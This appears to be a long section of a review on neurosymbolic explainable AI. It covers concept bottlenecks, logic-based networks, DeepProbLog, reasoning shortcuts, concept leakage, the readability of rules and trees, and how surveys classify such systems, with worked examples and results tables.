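In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) avoided this guesswork by choosing the names in advance. Their model predicts a fixed set of concepts, such as "bone spur" or "black wing", from the image, and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Almost any network can be converted into such a model by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and penalising errors in the predicted concepts during training.

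*Concept Bottleneck Models* compared three ways of training the two stages. In independent training, the second stage learns from the recorded concepts. In sequential training, it learns from the first stage's predictions. In joint training, both stages learn together, so the final answer can influence what the concept neurons do. The tasks were grading arthritis in knee X-rays using ten clinical concepts and identifying 200 bird species using 112 attributes.

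| Training | Error in arthritis grade | Species wrong | Bird attributes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (using probes) |

The bottleneck cost nothing on the X-rays and at least 2.4 percentage points on the birds.

A user can also correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that concept's value and get a new prediction. In simulations, correcting some of the mistaken concepts improved accuracy substantially. Changing a concept's value shows how the model's prediction depends on it, but not whether the concept causes the disease. A model can use swelling to predict arthritis even if reducing the swelling would not affect the joint.

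Stan and colleagues class concept bottlenecks as hybrids in which symbolic reasoning operates on the concepts. In Koh and colleagues' models, however, the second stage is a small neural network for the X-rays and a set of weighted sums for the birds. The trace lists named concepts and their values, but no rule connects them to the answer.

### Formulas from a network of concepts

*Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) presents a network that supplies the missing rule. The network takes concepts as inputs and learns to rely on only a few of them for each class.

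The network first scores each concept *j* by adding up the sizes of the weights that lead out of it, which gives γⱼ. It then multiplies the concept's value by

e^((γⱼ − γ_max)/τ)

where γ_max is the highest score and τ controls how quickly the multiplier falls. The top concept keeps its full value, and lower-scoring ones shrink. An extra term in the training loss measures how evenly importance is spread across the concepts (its entropy), and so pushes the network to concentrate on a few. Here is an invented health-risk example with τ = 1:

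| Concept | Score γ | Multiplier | In the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60 | 3.0 | 1.00 | yes |
| Smoker | 2.8 | 0.82 | yes |
| Hypertensive | 2.6 | 0.67 | yes |
| Left-handed | 1.0 | 0.14 | no |

To write the formula, the method keeps the concepts whose multipliers are at least 0.5 and rounds their values to yes or no. It runs the data through the network and records which combinations of values lead to the output "high". It then writes each combination as a conjunction and joins the conjunctions with OR. If the network outputs "high" for patients over 60 who smoke, are hypertensive or both, the formula simplifies to "over 60 AND (smoker OR hypertensive)".

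The formula omits left-handedness, but the network still receives it at 14% strength. Rounding loses more information. The formula is therefore an approximation of the network, and Barbiero and colleagues measured its fidelity on cases held out of training:

| Task | Entropy network accuracy | Decision tree accuracy | Ordinary network accuracy | Formula's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival in intensive care | 79.1% | 77.5% | 77.8% | 79.1% |
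| Whether a country is an electoral democracy | 94.5% | 85.6% | 94.5% | 90.9% |
| Odd or even digit | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Bird species | 93.0% | 81.6% | 93.1% | 99.9% |

The entropy network also beat Bayesian Rule Lists, a method that learns rules directly from data. These comparisons used the network's own predictions. The formulas, which are the part people read, were slightly less accurate than the rules from trees and rule lists, though much shorter. The researchers limited the height of the trees to keep their rules to a comparable length, which may have reduced the trees' accuracy.

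For intensive care patients, the formula's predictions differ from the network's in about one case in five. The concepts in the formula also varied between training runs, with a consistency score of 29%, compared with 40% for trees. Barbiero and colleagues describe the method as explainable by design. The network is built to be easy to summarise, but it doesn't use the formula to make predictions, so a doctor reading the formula has the same reasons for doubt as with any surrogate.

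### Łukasiewicz networks: reading the formula exactly

Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, tries to remove the approximation by making every neuron a logical operation. Łukasiewicz logic allows truth values between 0 and 1 and defines its operations with simple arithmetic:

```
NOT x    = 1 - x
x AND y  = max(0, x + y - 1)
x OR y   = min(1, x + y)
```

A neuron that adds its weighted inputs and a bias, then limits the result to between 0 and 1, can compute logical operations. With weights of 1, it computes AND if the bias is −1 and OR if the bias is 0. Changing an input's weight to −1 and adjusting the bias to match negates that input. If every neuron has one of these forms, the network is a logical formula that can be extracted without losing information.

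Ordinary training produces weights like 0.83, so the method has to push them to −1, 0 or 1, a process Leandro calls crystallisation. One training strategy crystallised the weights in all ten runs on an artificial problem called MONK-3 but in none of the runs on a breast cancer dataset. Two others always crystallised them, but usually produced neurons that fit no single operation, so the method had to approximate those neurons.

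The best MONK-3 run produced the formula "NOT (body shape OR jacket colour)", where each name stands for a yes-or-no feature. It classified 97.2% of the 432 test cases correctly. The formula matches the network exactly, so the network also gets the other 12 cases wrong. TREPAN's trees and KBANN's extracted rules often failed to reproduce their networks' mistakes.

So far, this exactness comes with poor accuracy. Across six datasets, the average accuracy of the three strategies ranged from 47% to 71%. Leandro highlights a heart disease formula that uses five measurements, reaches 85% accuracy and identifies 21 of 24 patients with the disease. But the ten runs averaged for that strategy all scored exactly 60%, about what a network would get by classifying everyone as healthy. The 85% run can't be one of them, so it shows what the method can achieve rather than its typical result.

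The formula also takes some care to read, because in this logic two conditions that are each half true give an AND of zero. For one healthy patient, the formula combines 0.27 and 0.21 into max(0, 0.27 + 0.21 − 1) = 0. Anyone can check this by hand, but someone who reads AND in the everyday sense would misjudge patients with intermediate values.

### DeepProbLog: learning symbols from a rule

In all the designs that use named concepts, someone has to supply the concepts, either as inputs or as labels on training images. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced a programming language in which a network can learn its symbols from the rule that uses them. The programmer writes the rule, and the network's outputs serve as the probabilities of the facts in it.

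The standard demonstration is adding two handwritten digits. The training data contain pairs of images and their sums, but no labels for the individual digits. The program says that the sum is *z* if the first image shows *x*, the second shows *y*, and *x* + *y* = *z*. Suppose the network gives these probabilities for a pair labelled 5:

| | "2" | "3" | "8" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
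| Second image | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Only "2 + 3" and "3 + 2" give the right sum, so

P(sum is 5) = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48

Training raises this probability. Adding 0.01 to "2" for the first image would add 0.007 to the total, while adding it to "3" would add only 0.002, so the correction raises "2" more than "3". Over many pairs, the network can learn to read digits that nobody labelled. *Using DeepProbLog to perform Complex Event Processing on an Audio Stream* (2021) describes the general method, in which the system converts the program into a circuit of additions and multiplications and passes corrections back through the circuit to the network.

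Semantic loss uses a similar sum of probabilities, but only as a penalty during training, whereas DeepProbLog also uses the rule to make predictions. DeepProbLog's logic is also more expressive. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) points out that semantic loss is limited to propositional logic, while rules in DeepProbLog can describe objects and their relations.

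### Right sums from misread digits

Suppose the digits 2 and 3 appear only with each other in the training pairs, while the other digits appear in every combination. A network that reads every 2 as a 3 and every 3 as a 2 still gets 5 each time. Swapping the "2" and "3" columns in the table above leaves the probability at 0.48, so both readings have the same training loss.

D'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, describe such cases as reasoning shortcuts: the network finds an interpretation that technically satisfies the knowledge it was given but isn't the intended one. In this example there are five wrong interpretations, assuming the network reads each digit consistently:

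| 2s read as | 3s read as | Answer to 2 + 3 | Answer to 2 + 2 | Answer to 3 + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| **2** | **3** | **5** | **4** | **6** |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The training data don't need to leave out many combinations. Suppose every pair contains one even and one odd digit, and all 25 such combinations occur. The network can then read every even digit as one higher and every odd digit as one lower, which gives the right sum every time even though it misreads all ten digits. For 4 + 7, its trace is "5 + 6 = 11".

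This is the main objection to treating a trace as an explanation. The arithmetic in that trace is valid, and the model did use it to compute the answer, but anyone who reads the trace as a statement about the images will be misled. Testing the model on more sums of the same kind won't reveal the problem, and neither will measuring fidelity, because the trace matches the model perfectly.

Checking the symbols themselves does reveal the error. If the network misreads only 2s and 3s, and all digits are equally common, a random sample of 20 labelled images would miss the problem about 1% of the time. Digits are easy to label, but in other applications labels may be hard to get. The same problem could arise with the rule for misleading posts, which treats its three conditions alike. If the network were trained only on the final verdict, it could swap "altered image" and "image from another context"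 without changing any answer. A moderator would then see the wrong reason for removing a post.

It is harder to establish how often trained hybrids take such shortcuts in practice. Delvecchio and colleagues criticise the field for testing new methods on artificial tasks tailored to them, which they consider unsuitable for comparing methods. Success on digit addition, where every digit appears in every combination, is weak evidence of how a method will perform on tasks where the data do not determine what the symbols mean.

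Pairing a language model with a symbolic reasoner raises the same problem but makes it easier to inspect. QA-NatVer, one of the systems in the survey by Delvecchio and colleagues, checks factual claims against evidence. It matches phrases in the claim to phrases in the evidence, assigns each match a logical relation such as "means the same", and uses a small automaton to combine the relations into a verdict. If it wrongly treats "smokes" and "used to smoke" as meaning the same, the verdict can be wrong even if the rest of the proof is valid. But the proof shows both phrases and the relation, so a reader can spot the error without labelled data. The survey reports that QA-NatVer was notably less accurate than an opaque competitor and attributes the gap to a small training set. A later version for tables had trouble matching exact numbers.

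### When a concept carries extra information

A concept can also be correct and still mislead, if its value carries information that its name doesn't mention. Researchers call this concept leakage. Take a jointly trained health-risk model with a concept neuron for "smoker", where values above 0.5 count as yes. The second stage answers "high" only above 0.8:

| Patient | Value of "smoker" | Concept shown to the doctor | Answer |
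|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker, has had a lung scan | 0.95 | yes | high |
| Smoker, no lung scan | 0.70 | yes | low |
| Non-smoker | 0.10 | no | low |

The concept is right for all three patients, but the answer for the smokers depends on the scan. The doctor sees "smoker: yes" and "high" for the first patient and draws the wrong conclusion.

In Koh and colleagues' bird experiments, joint training cut the species error from about 24% to 19.9%, while the attribute error fell only from 3.4% to 3.1%. Sequential training also passed on the concepts' exact scores but did not reduce the species error, so the improvement came from letting the species labels shape the concept neurons. Those neurons may have become better at predicting the attributes that matter most, but they may also have begun to encode other information about the species.

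Low attribute error doesn't prove that the trace is a true explanation, partly because of how the researchers prepared the labels. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings. A network could therefore score well by recognising a crow from its beak and reporting the attributes assigned to all crows, even when the wings are hidden in the photograph.

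*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) used post-hoc explanation methods to examine the learned concepts and concluded that they did not correspond to anything semantically meaningful in the input. These methods can themselves be wrong, but the result fits the incentive that the labels create. The paper also questioned joint training, which Koh and colleagues had favoured.

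### What helps

Some shortcuts disappear with a few well-chosen training examples. In the even-and-odd problem, adding pairs of 4s labelled 8 forces the network to read a 4 as 4. The sums of 4 with odd digits then determine all the odd digits, and those determine the remaining even ones. In practice, training also has to give these few examples enough weight, since ignoring them barely raises the network's average loss.

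Labelling the concepts is more direct. On the bird attributes, Koh and colleagues' labelled bottlenecks had about a third of the error of probes on an ordinary network. But labels are expensive, and *CHOQOLATE* (2026) reports that researchers can now build bottlenecks without labelling concepts image by image, using models trained to match images with text, above all CLIP. The concept "black wing" then depends on how CLIP relates the phrase to the picture, so users have to trust a second network.

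Independent training removes the incentive for leakage. The first stage learns only to predict the recorded concepts, and the second learns from values of 0 and 1, so encoding information from a lung scan in the difference between 0.70 and 0.95 wouldn't reduce either stage's training error. In Koh and colleagues' comparison, the error rate on bird species was 4.1 percentage points higher with independent training than with joint training, and the error on the X-rays was about 4% larger. Rounding the concepts before the second stage uses them prevents leakage more reliably, because rounded concepts that are all correct can't carry any other information.

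Independent training wouldn't help with the birds' labels, because a first stage can match them by recognising the crow and reporting its usual attributes. Fixing this would require labels for what is visible in each photograph. ProtoTree has a similar problem with backgrounds. Nauta and colleagues suggest letting a person replace an unwanted prototype with a better patch, but they leave this for future work.

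Correcting one concept at a time helps test for both problems. In the leakage example, the doctor can confirm that the second patient smokes by setting the value to 1. The answer then changes from "low" to "high", although the displayed concept was already "yes". In the digit example, the network classifies the digits in 4 + 7 as 5 and 6 and answers 11. Correcting the 5 to a 4 gives 4 + 6 = 10, so a true correction makes a right answer wrong. With a sound rule, this can happen only if another symbol is also wrong.

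## Which rule sets and trees result, and can people use them?

An extracted rule or a trace can describe a model correctly and still be useless to a doctor who can't follow it. The form of the rules affects how long an explanation is, which answers it covers, and what mistakes a reader is likely to make.

### The forms side by side

Ciatto and colleagues sort extracted knowledge by how the rules are arranged (its shape) and by what a single rule can express. The first four rows below are shapes, and the last three are kinds of rule that can appear inside them, as M-of-N tests do in TREPAN's trees.

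| Form | What the reader does | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Rule set | Checks the rules in any order | IF over 60 AND smoker THEN high |
| Rule list | Stops at the first rule that applies | IF 60 or under THEN low; ELSE IF smoker THEN high |
| Decision tree | Follows one path from the root | over 60 → non-smoker → hypertensive → high |
| Decision table | Finds the column that matches the case | over 60: yes; smoker: yes; hypertensive: either; risk: high |
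| M-of-N rule | Counts the true conditions | IF at least 2 of (over 60, smoker, hypertensive) THEN high |
| Fuzzy rule | Combines degrees of truth | IF older (0.8) AND hypertensive (0.7) THEN high |
| Oblique rule | Works out a weighted sum | IF 0 < room temperature + heating < 100 THEN liquid |

A decision table has a row for each input and for the output, and a column for each rule. Ciatto and colleagues give an example with three yes-or-no inputs, X, Y and Z, and three possible answers. The complete table has eight columns, one for every combination of inputs. Using a dash for inputs that don't matter cuts it to four columns, and the same logic can be written as a one-line rule list: if Y then A, else if X and Z then C, else B. A reader can see at a glance that the complete table covers every case and that no two rules conflict, but with 20 yes-or-no inputs it would need more than a million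 columns.

"AND" can mean different things in fuzzy rules, even though they look like ordinary rules. With the degrees in the table, taking the smaller value gives 0.7, multiplying the values, as the hybrid health-risk model did, gives 0.56, and Łukasiewicz logic gives 0.5. If "high" requires more than 0.5, the same rule gives "high" under the first two meanings and "low" under the third.

The oblique rule comes from *ReasonX*, which uses it to describe a cup of water in a heated room. If the room is at −10 degrees and heating adds 20, the sum is 10 and the water is liquid. The rule is easy to read because the sum is the water's temperature, whereas the weighted sums in the health-risk network combine age, smoking and blood pressure into a total with no familiar meaning.

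### Two rules, seven leaves

Suppose a model answers "yes" when (a AND b) OR (c AND d) is true. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, used this function to show how badly a tree can suit a simple idea. As a rule set it takes two rules, "IF a AND b THEN yes" and "IF c AND d THEN yes", with "no" as the default. As a tree it looks like this:

```
a?
  yes -> b?
           yes -> YES
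           no  -> c?
                    yes -> d?
                             yes -> YES
                             no  -> NO
                    no  -> NO
  no  -> c?
           yes -> d?
                    yes -> YES
                    no  -> NO
           no  -> NO
```

The tree has six tests and seven leaves, and the tests of c and d appear twice. The tree has to check c and d whether a or b fails, and its branches cannot rejoin, so each branch needs its own copy of these tests. A binary decision diagram avoids the copies, so it needs only four tests.

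The copies multiply as the function grows. With three pairs of conditions, the tree contains two copies of the whole two-pair tree, and so on:

| Pairs of conditions | Rules for "yes" | Tests in the smallest tree | Conditions on the longest path | Rules for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 62 | 10 | 32 |
| 10 | 10 | 2,046 | 20 | 1,024 |

The last column shows that the short rule set leaves out the reasons for a "no". Its two rules explain every "yes", but a "no" means only that neither rule applied. Stating the reasons for "no" in full takes four more rules, because at least one condition from each pair has to fail: "not a, not c", "not a, not d", "not b, not c" and "not b, not d". With ten pairs, there are 1,024 such rules. A bank's rule set that lists only the grounds for approval will be short and easy to read, but a rejected applicant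 will learn little from it. The tree is longer partly because it has a path for every case, whether the answer is "yes" or "no".

### Conditions that do no work

One path in the tree reads "a, not b, c, d, therefore yes". The last two conditions are enough on their own, since the answer is "yes" whenever c and d hold. Most of the other paths have the same fault:

| Path | Answer | Conditions that suffice |
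|---|---|---|
| a, b | yes | a, b |
| a, not b, c, d | yes | c, d |
| not a, c, d | yes | c, d |
| not a, not c | no | not a, not c |
| not a, c, not d | no | not a, not d |
| a, not b, not c | no | not b, not c |
| a, not b, c, not d | no | not b, not d |

Five of the seven paths include at least one unnecessary condition, and seven of the 21 conditions could be removed. If all 16 combinations of inputs are equally common, half of all cases end on one of these five paths. The tree as a whole still needs every test. The unnecessary conditions arise because the tree has to test a before it reaches a point where the answer depends only on c and d.

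A program can find unnecessary conditions by removing one at a time and checking whether the rest still rule out every path to the opposite answer. For example, a can be removed from "a, not b, c, d" because two of the four paths to "no" require "not c" and the other two require "not d", so c and d rule out all of them. "Not b" can be removed for the same reason. Removing c as well would allow the path "not a, not c", so c has to stay, and so does d. Izza and colleagues proved that the time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the tree, and in their experiments it was negligible.

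The same researchers ran two tree-learning programs on public datasets to see how often the fault occurs in practice. Most of the trees had paths with unnecessary conditions, and for a significant number of datasets, most of the paths had them. In some trees, these paths covered up to 98% of all possible inputs. Every combination of input values counts equally in that figure, so the share of real cases could be higher or lower.

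Even very small trees can have paths with unnecessary conditions. On a teaching dataset about whether the weather suits tennis, a commercial program for building optimal trees produced the path "humidity high, outlook overcast, therefore play", although "outlook overcast" alone was enough to conclude "play".

A better learning algorithm won't rid decision trees of unnecessary conditions. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found such conditions in trees from several learning programs, in textbook examples, and in provably optimal trees. They also proved that trees without unnecessary conditions can represent only a very restricted class of functions. They conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable, if that means giving short explanations. They worry, for instance, that the extra conditions might distract a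 physician from the symptoms that matter.

That conclusion seems too strong because a program can remove the surplus, which also answers the similar objection to Rudin's approach. The full paths remain useful for showing what would have to change to get the other answer. For the case "a, not b, c, d", the neighbouring path "a, not b, not c, therefore no" shows that making c false would be enough. Izza and colleagues proved that every minimal set of such changes corresponds to one of the tree's paths.

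Shortening a rule needs more care when the tree is a surrogate for a network. The rule "c AND d" covers cases from several leaves, and the tree may match the network better at some leaves than at others. Suppose the leaf for "a, not b, c, d" receives 50 cases with a fidelity of 98%, the leaf for "not a, c, d" receives 150 with a fidelity of 80%, and a, b, c and d are never all true in the same case. The shortened rule has a fidelity of 84.5%. It is still true of the tree, but a program that showed it with the first leaf's fidelity of 98% would overstate how well it describes the network.

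### Do rules and trees dominate?

Stan and colleagues state that rule sets and decision trees remain the dominant kind of explanation, but they don't give a total for each form. They do list the studies in each of their categories, and counting the entries gives these totals:

| Extraction | Entries | Hybrid designs | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 22 | Logic layers | 32 |
| Knowledge graphs and ontologies | 20 | Relational learning | 21 |
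| Decision trees | 13 | Neuro-fuzzy systems | 18 |
| Natural language | 11 | Neural modules and programs | 16 |
| Programs and logic | 9 | Concept models | 13 |
| Fuzzy rules | 5 | Neural decision trees | 10 |
| | | Other | 21 |
| **Total** | **80** | **Total** | **131** |

The totals differ slightly from the survey's own figures of 79 and 123, partly because some studies appear in more than one list.

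Ordinary rules and trees make up 44% of the extraction entries, and fuzzy rules bring the share to exactly half. Together they are the largest group, but explanations based on knowledge graphs are almost as common as rules.

Among hybrids, the claim depends on what counts as a rule. Neural decision trees and neuro-fuzzy systems (networks built to compute fuzzy rules) account for only 21% of the entries. Logic layers show which logical clauses were active, and relational systems show chains of facts that work much like the conditions of a rule. Including both raises the share to 62%. But a clause inside a logic layer may be much harder to read than "IF over 60 AND smoker THEN high", so the 62% figure is a poor guide to how many hybrids produce rules an ordinary reader could use.

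Rules have a much clearer lead in the survey by Ciatto and colleagues, which reaches back to the 1980s. Of the 132 extraction methods in its summary table, 23 produce trees, three produce knowledge graphs and nearly all the others produce rule lists. The survey has no separate category for rule sets, so we can't tell how many of these "lists" a person could safely read in any order. About 24 methods use fuzzy rules, six use oblique rules and only eight use M-of-N rules, although the M-of-N form made some of TREPAN's trees and the rules from KBANN much more compact.

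Ciatto and colleagues suggest that rule lists are popular because they are simple to read and easy for algorithms to handle. For example, an extraction method can build an ordinary rule by considering one input at a time. A form could therefore become standard because it is convenient to produce rather than because it is easy to read.

### What readers do with them

Stan and colleagues found few studies that tested symbolic explanations on people. The most direct comparison of forms, by Huysmans and colleagues in 2011, is older than most of the work they reviewed. It asked people to solve problems using decision tables, trees and rules. Participants were most accurate, fastest and most confident with tables, and found them the easiest to use. Yet extraction methods hardly ever produce tables. The result applies to models small enough to fit in a table and might not hold for larger ones.

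The forms that logicians consider simple may not be the ones people find easy. Stan and colleagues cite an experiment by Booth and colleagues (2019), who gave people different but logically equivalent explanations of decisions in motorway driving, emergency triage and a children's game. Comprehension depended on the topic, the length of the formula and the use of negation. The formal properties that researchers usually associate with readability predicted it poorly. The effect of negation is a problem for trees, because many of their paths consist largely of failed conditions. For example, shortening the path "a, not b, c, not d" to "not b, not d" removes two conditions but leaves both negations.

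The words in a rule matter as well as its structure. Confalonieri and colleagues (2021) extended TREPAN to use an ontology, a formal vocabulary for a subject, so that its trees favour more general and familiar concepts. According to Stan and colleagues, this can make surrogate trees easier to understand.

Rules can help people understand a system without helping them make better decisions. *ReasonX* cites van der Waa and colleagues (2021) among the evidence that rules are effective for the people who use a model. Their experiment compared rule-based explanations, example-based explanations and no explanation in a system that gave advice on managing diabetes. The rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system, but neither kind of explanation improved their decisions, and both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

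A much larger study supports the same conclusion. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) treats interpretability as something researchers cannot measure directly, so its experiments varied two factors that researchers can control, the number of inputs and whether people could see inside the model. The experiments measured how well people could predict the model's output, how far they departed from its advice, and whether they noticed its errors.

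In the experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, people who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But people who could see inside the model were worse at spotting and correcting its large mistakes, possibly because the extra information overwhelmed them. The models were linear formulas for the prices of flats, not rule sets. The effect could be weaker for short rules, because a rule with two conditions contains less to absorb than a formula with eight weights, but a tree with 2,046 tests contains far more.

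Cognitive biases may also lead people to misread rules, and *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) discusses twenty of them, with possible remedies. One is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more probable than a general one that includes it. A reader might therefore find "over 60, non-smoker and hypertensive, therefore high" more convincing than "over 60 and hypertensive, therefore high", though the second rule covers every patient the first does. If so, unnecessary conditions in tree paths would make an explanation more persuasive as well as longer.

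Another bias is to read a rule backwards. "IF over 60 AND smoker THEN high" doesn't mean that all high-risk patients are smokers over 60. Among the ten patients in the first section, the network rated four "high", and only two of them were smokers over 60.

Kliegr and colleagues take these effects from general psychology and say that experiments with machine-learning rules still have to confirm them. Such experiments would be fairly simple. For example, researchers could show people the same rule with and without its unnecessary conditions and ask how much they trust each version.

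### Letting readers edit the rules

In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) let people rewrite explanations as well as read them. They first asked 14 university students to write rules for predicting income, house prices and heart disease. The students could see how accurate their rules were and received a guideline rule for each task.

The guideline rules were more accurate, but most students preferred rules that matched their own reasoning. One said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic." Students often struggled to choose thresholds, such as the age or blood pressure at which a prediction should change. Many kept revising their rules without reaching an accuracy they were happy with, and some gave up and started again.

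Chen and colleagues then built CoExplain, which combines extraction with injection. It fits a decision tree to a neural network and shows the tree to the user. If the user rewrites the rules, CoExplain converts them into an equivalent network, much as KBANN did, and can train it further. On request, it suggests better thresholds or rearranges the tree, while trying to stay close to what the user wrote.

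A study with 43 participants compared CoExplain with a read-only explanation and with rules that people edited without help. Both kinds of editing improved people's understanding and brought the model closer to their views. CoExplain required fewer edits and less time than unaided editing. It also came close to the best accuracy the model could achieve while keeping much of the users' initial knowledge.

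Part of the gain in understanding may arise because editing changes the model. Someone who rewrites a model's rules makes it more like their own thinking, and so easier for them to predict. Editing therefore looks promising for building a new model with the people who will use it. The gain is weaker evidence that editing helps people understand a network that is already in use and that they can't change.

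Other people who use explanations may share the students' preference for familiar rules. A doctor might reject a faithful rule because it seems strange, or accept an unfaithful one because it sounds right, as most of the law students did in the bail experiment. To test whether editing protects against this, researchers could let people edit a surrogate's rules and then measure how well those people predict the unchanged network's outputs.

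## How do surveys classify studies, and why do they disagree?

A count of hybrids depends on what the people counting take a hybrid to be. Researchers have proposed several ways of sorting this literature, and five of them start from different questions:

| Scheme | Question | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) | How much of the network does an extraction method use? | Pedagogical, decompositional, eclectic |
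| Kautz (2022) | How do the neural and symbolic parts connect? | Six patterns of architecture |
| Ciatto and colleagues | Does symbolic knowledge come out of the model or go into it? | Extraction, injection |
| Stan and colleagues | When and how do the symbols act? | Extraction, injection, hybrid |
| Delvecchio and colleagues | What does the system do with rules? | Rule mining, rule enforcement, program synthesis |

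### What each scheme sorts

The 1995 scheme covers extraction only. Ciatto and colleagues adopt its main distinction but reduce it to two categories. They call a method decompositional if it inspects the model's internal parameters "even partially", and pedagogical otherwise. HERETIC, which Al Iqbal calls eclectic, is therefore decompositional in their scheme.

One survey mainly divides methods into extraction (132 methods) and injection (117). It sorts the extraction methods along five dimensions. Three come from earlier surveys, namely the learning task, how far the method looks inside the model, and the shape of the result. The survey adds the type of input data and the expressiveness of the rules. TREPAN, for example, is a pedagogical method for classification that produces trees with M-of-N tests. The survey covers support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, as well as neural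 networks.

Kautz's scheme describes whole systems. Stan and colleagues summarise its six patterns in a table and match each one to their own categories:

| Kautz's pattern | How the parts connect | Example | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic Neuro symbolic | Symbols go in and come out, with a network in between | Language models | None |
| Symbolic[Neuro] | A symbolic program calls a network | Game-playing search | Hybrid |
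| Neuro ∣ Symbolic | A network turns raw input into symbols for a reasoner | Questions about pictures | Hybrid |
| Neuro: Symbolic→Neuro | Rules or solvers produce the training data or labels | Solver-generated labels | Injection |
| NeuroSymbolic | The designer compiles rules into the network's structure | Logic layers | Injection |
| Neuro[Symbolic] | A network calls a symbolic program | Agents that call planners | Hybrid |

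Extraction is missing from the last column because Kautz classifies systems by how they are built, and a tree that describes a trained network is not part of that network.

Delvecchio and colleagues group systems by what they do with rules. Rule mining learns readable rules from many kinds of data, not necessarily including a trained network's outputs. Rule enforcement makes a system obey rules, through either a specially built network or a penalty in training. Program synthesis produces readable programs. Their survey covers only systems that combine a network with a symbolic component, and they distinguish rules that guide a prediction from explanations reconstructed afterwards.

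Two systems that appear in both recent surveys show that rule mining is not another name for extraction. Delvecchio and colleagues classify NeSyFOLD as rule mining, and Stan and colleagues classify it as extraction. But TabVer, which checks claims against tables, is rule mining according to Delvecchio and colleagues and a hybrid according to Stan and colleagues. Both labels for TabVer can be right, because it builds a proof for each claim, which involves finding symbolic structure in data and is also a step in computing the answer.

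### Networks built from rules

The most consequential disagreement is about how to classify networks whose structure follows rules. Ciatto and colleagues classify a method as injection if it alters a model's structure to follow given knowledge, so KBANN clearly qualifies.

Stan and colleagues do the same with restrictions on the architecture. But a layer that evaluates logical clauses can also meet their definition of a hybrid, because it performs a logical operation on every input.

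Their article places such networks in both categories. The table above matches Kautz's NeuroSymbolic pattern to injection and gives "logic-tensor" layers as an example. The text of the same section instead uses NeuroSymbolic for a type of hybrid that includes logic layers, neural decision trees and neuro-fuzzy systems. The later list of studies follows the text, so it includes the paper *Logic Tensor Networks* among the hybrids.

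This choice affects the survey's main result. The lists of logic layers, neural decision trees and neuro-fuzzy systems contain 59 different studies. Moving all of them to injection, as the table implies, would give:

| | Extraction | Injection | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published totals | 79 (29%) | 71 (26%) | 123 (45%) |
| Networks built from rules counted as injection | 79 (29%) | 130 (48%) | 64 (23%) |

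Hybrids would go from the largest group to the smallest without any change in the studies. This is an extreme case, because many of the 59 probably do run a symbolic step. But the 45% figure still can't be compared with a count from a survey that defines hybrids differently.

Stan and colleagues also classify concept bottlenecks inconsistently, listing them as hybrids in their taxonomy but as products of injection in a later table of recommended designs. Ciatto and colleagues divide explanation by design into models constrained by symbolic rules and models that are readable in themselves, then say that injection belongs with "the latter category". This is probably a slip, since their own definition of injection fits the first category much better.

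A remark in the table by Stan and colleagues suggests a solution. They write that rules compiled into a network can explain its answers when the compiled structures "remain inspectable". Whether they do depends on training. After training, KBANN needs a separate extraction step to show what its neurons compute, whereas every neuron in a fully crystallised Łukasiewicz network is still a readable logical operation.

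### Five systems under five schemes

The next table classifies five systems described earlier. Some placements are based on the published definitions because TREPAN and KBANN predate the period the two recent surveys cover, and Stan and colleagues do not list Frosst and Hinton's soft tree. The soft tree in the table is the version trained partly on a neural network's predictions.

| System | Andrews and colleagues | Kautz | Ciatto and colleagues | Stan and colleagues | Delvecchio and colleagues |
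|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN | Pedagogical | No place | Extraction | Extraction | Outside the scope |
| KBANN | Decompositional, for its extraction stage only | NeuroSymbolic | Injection | Injection or hybrid | Rule enforcement |
| Semantic loss | No place | Closest to Neuro: Symbolic→Neuro | Injection | Injection | Rule enforcement |
| Concept bottleneck with rules | No place | Neuro ∣ Symbolic | Injection if people supply the rules | Hybrid | Enforcement if people supply the rules, mining if the system learns them |
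| Distilled soft tree | Pedagogical | NeuroSymbolic, if it makes the predictions | Extraction | Extraction or hybrid | No clear place |

The schemes that cover TREPAN and semantic loss mostly agree on how to classify them. But semantic loss doesn't perfectly fit the definition by Ciatto and colleagues, who require the injected knowledge to serve the same purpose as the model. Knowledge for a credit classifier, for example, should itself encode a way of deciding who gets credit. A strict reading would exclude the "exactly one animal" condition used with semantic loss, which they surely didn't intend.

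KBANN is hard to classify partly because it combines injection with extraction, which Towell and Shavlik described in separate papers. A survey that classifies papers can put one under injection and the other under extraction, but one that classifies systems has to choose a single category or count KBANN twice.

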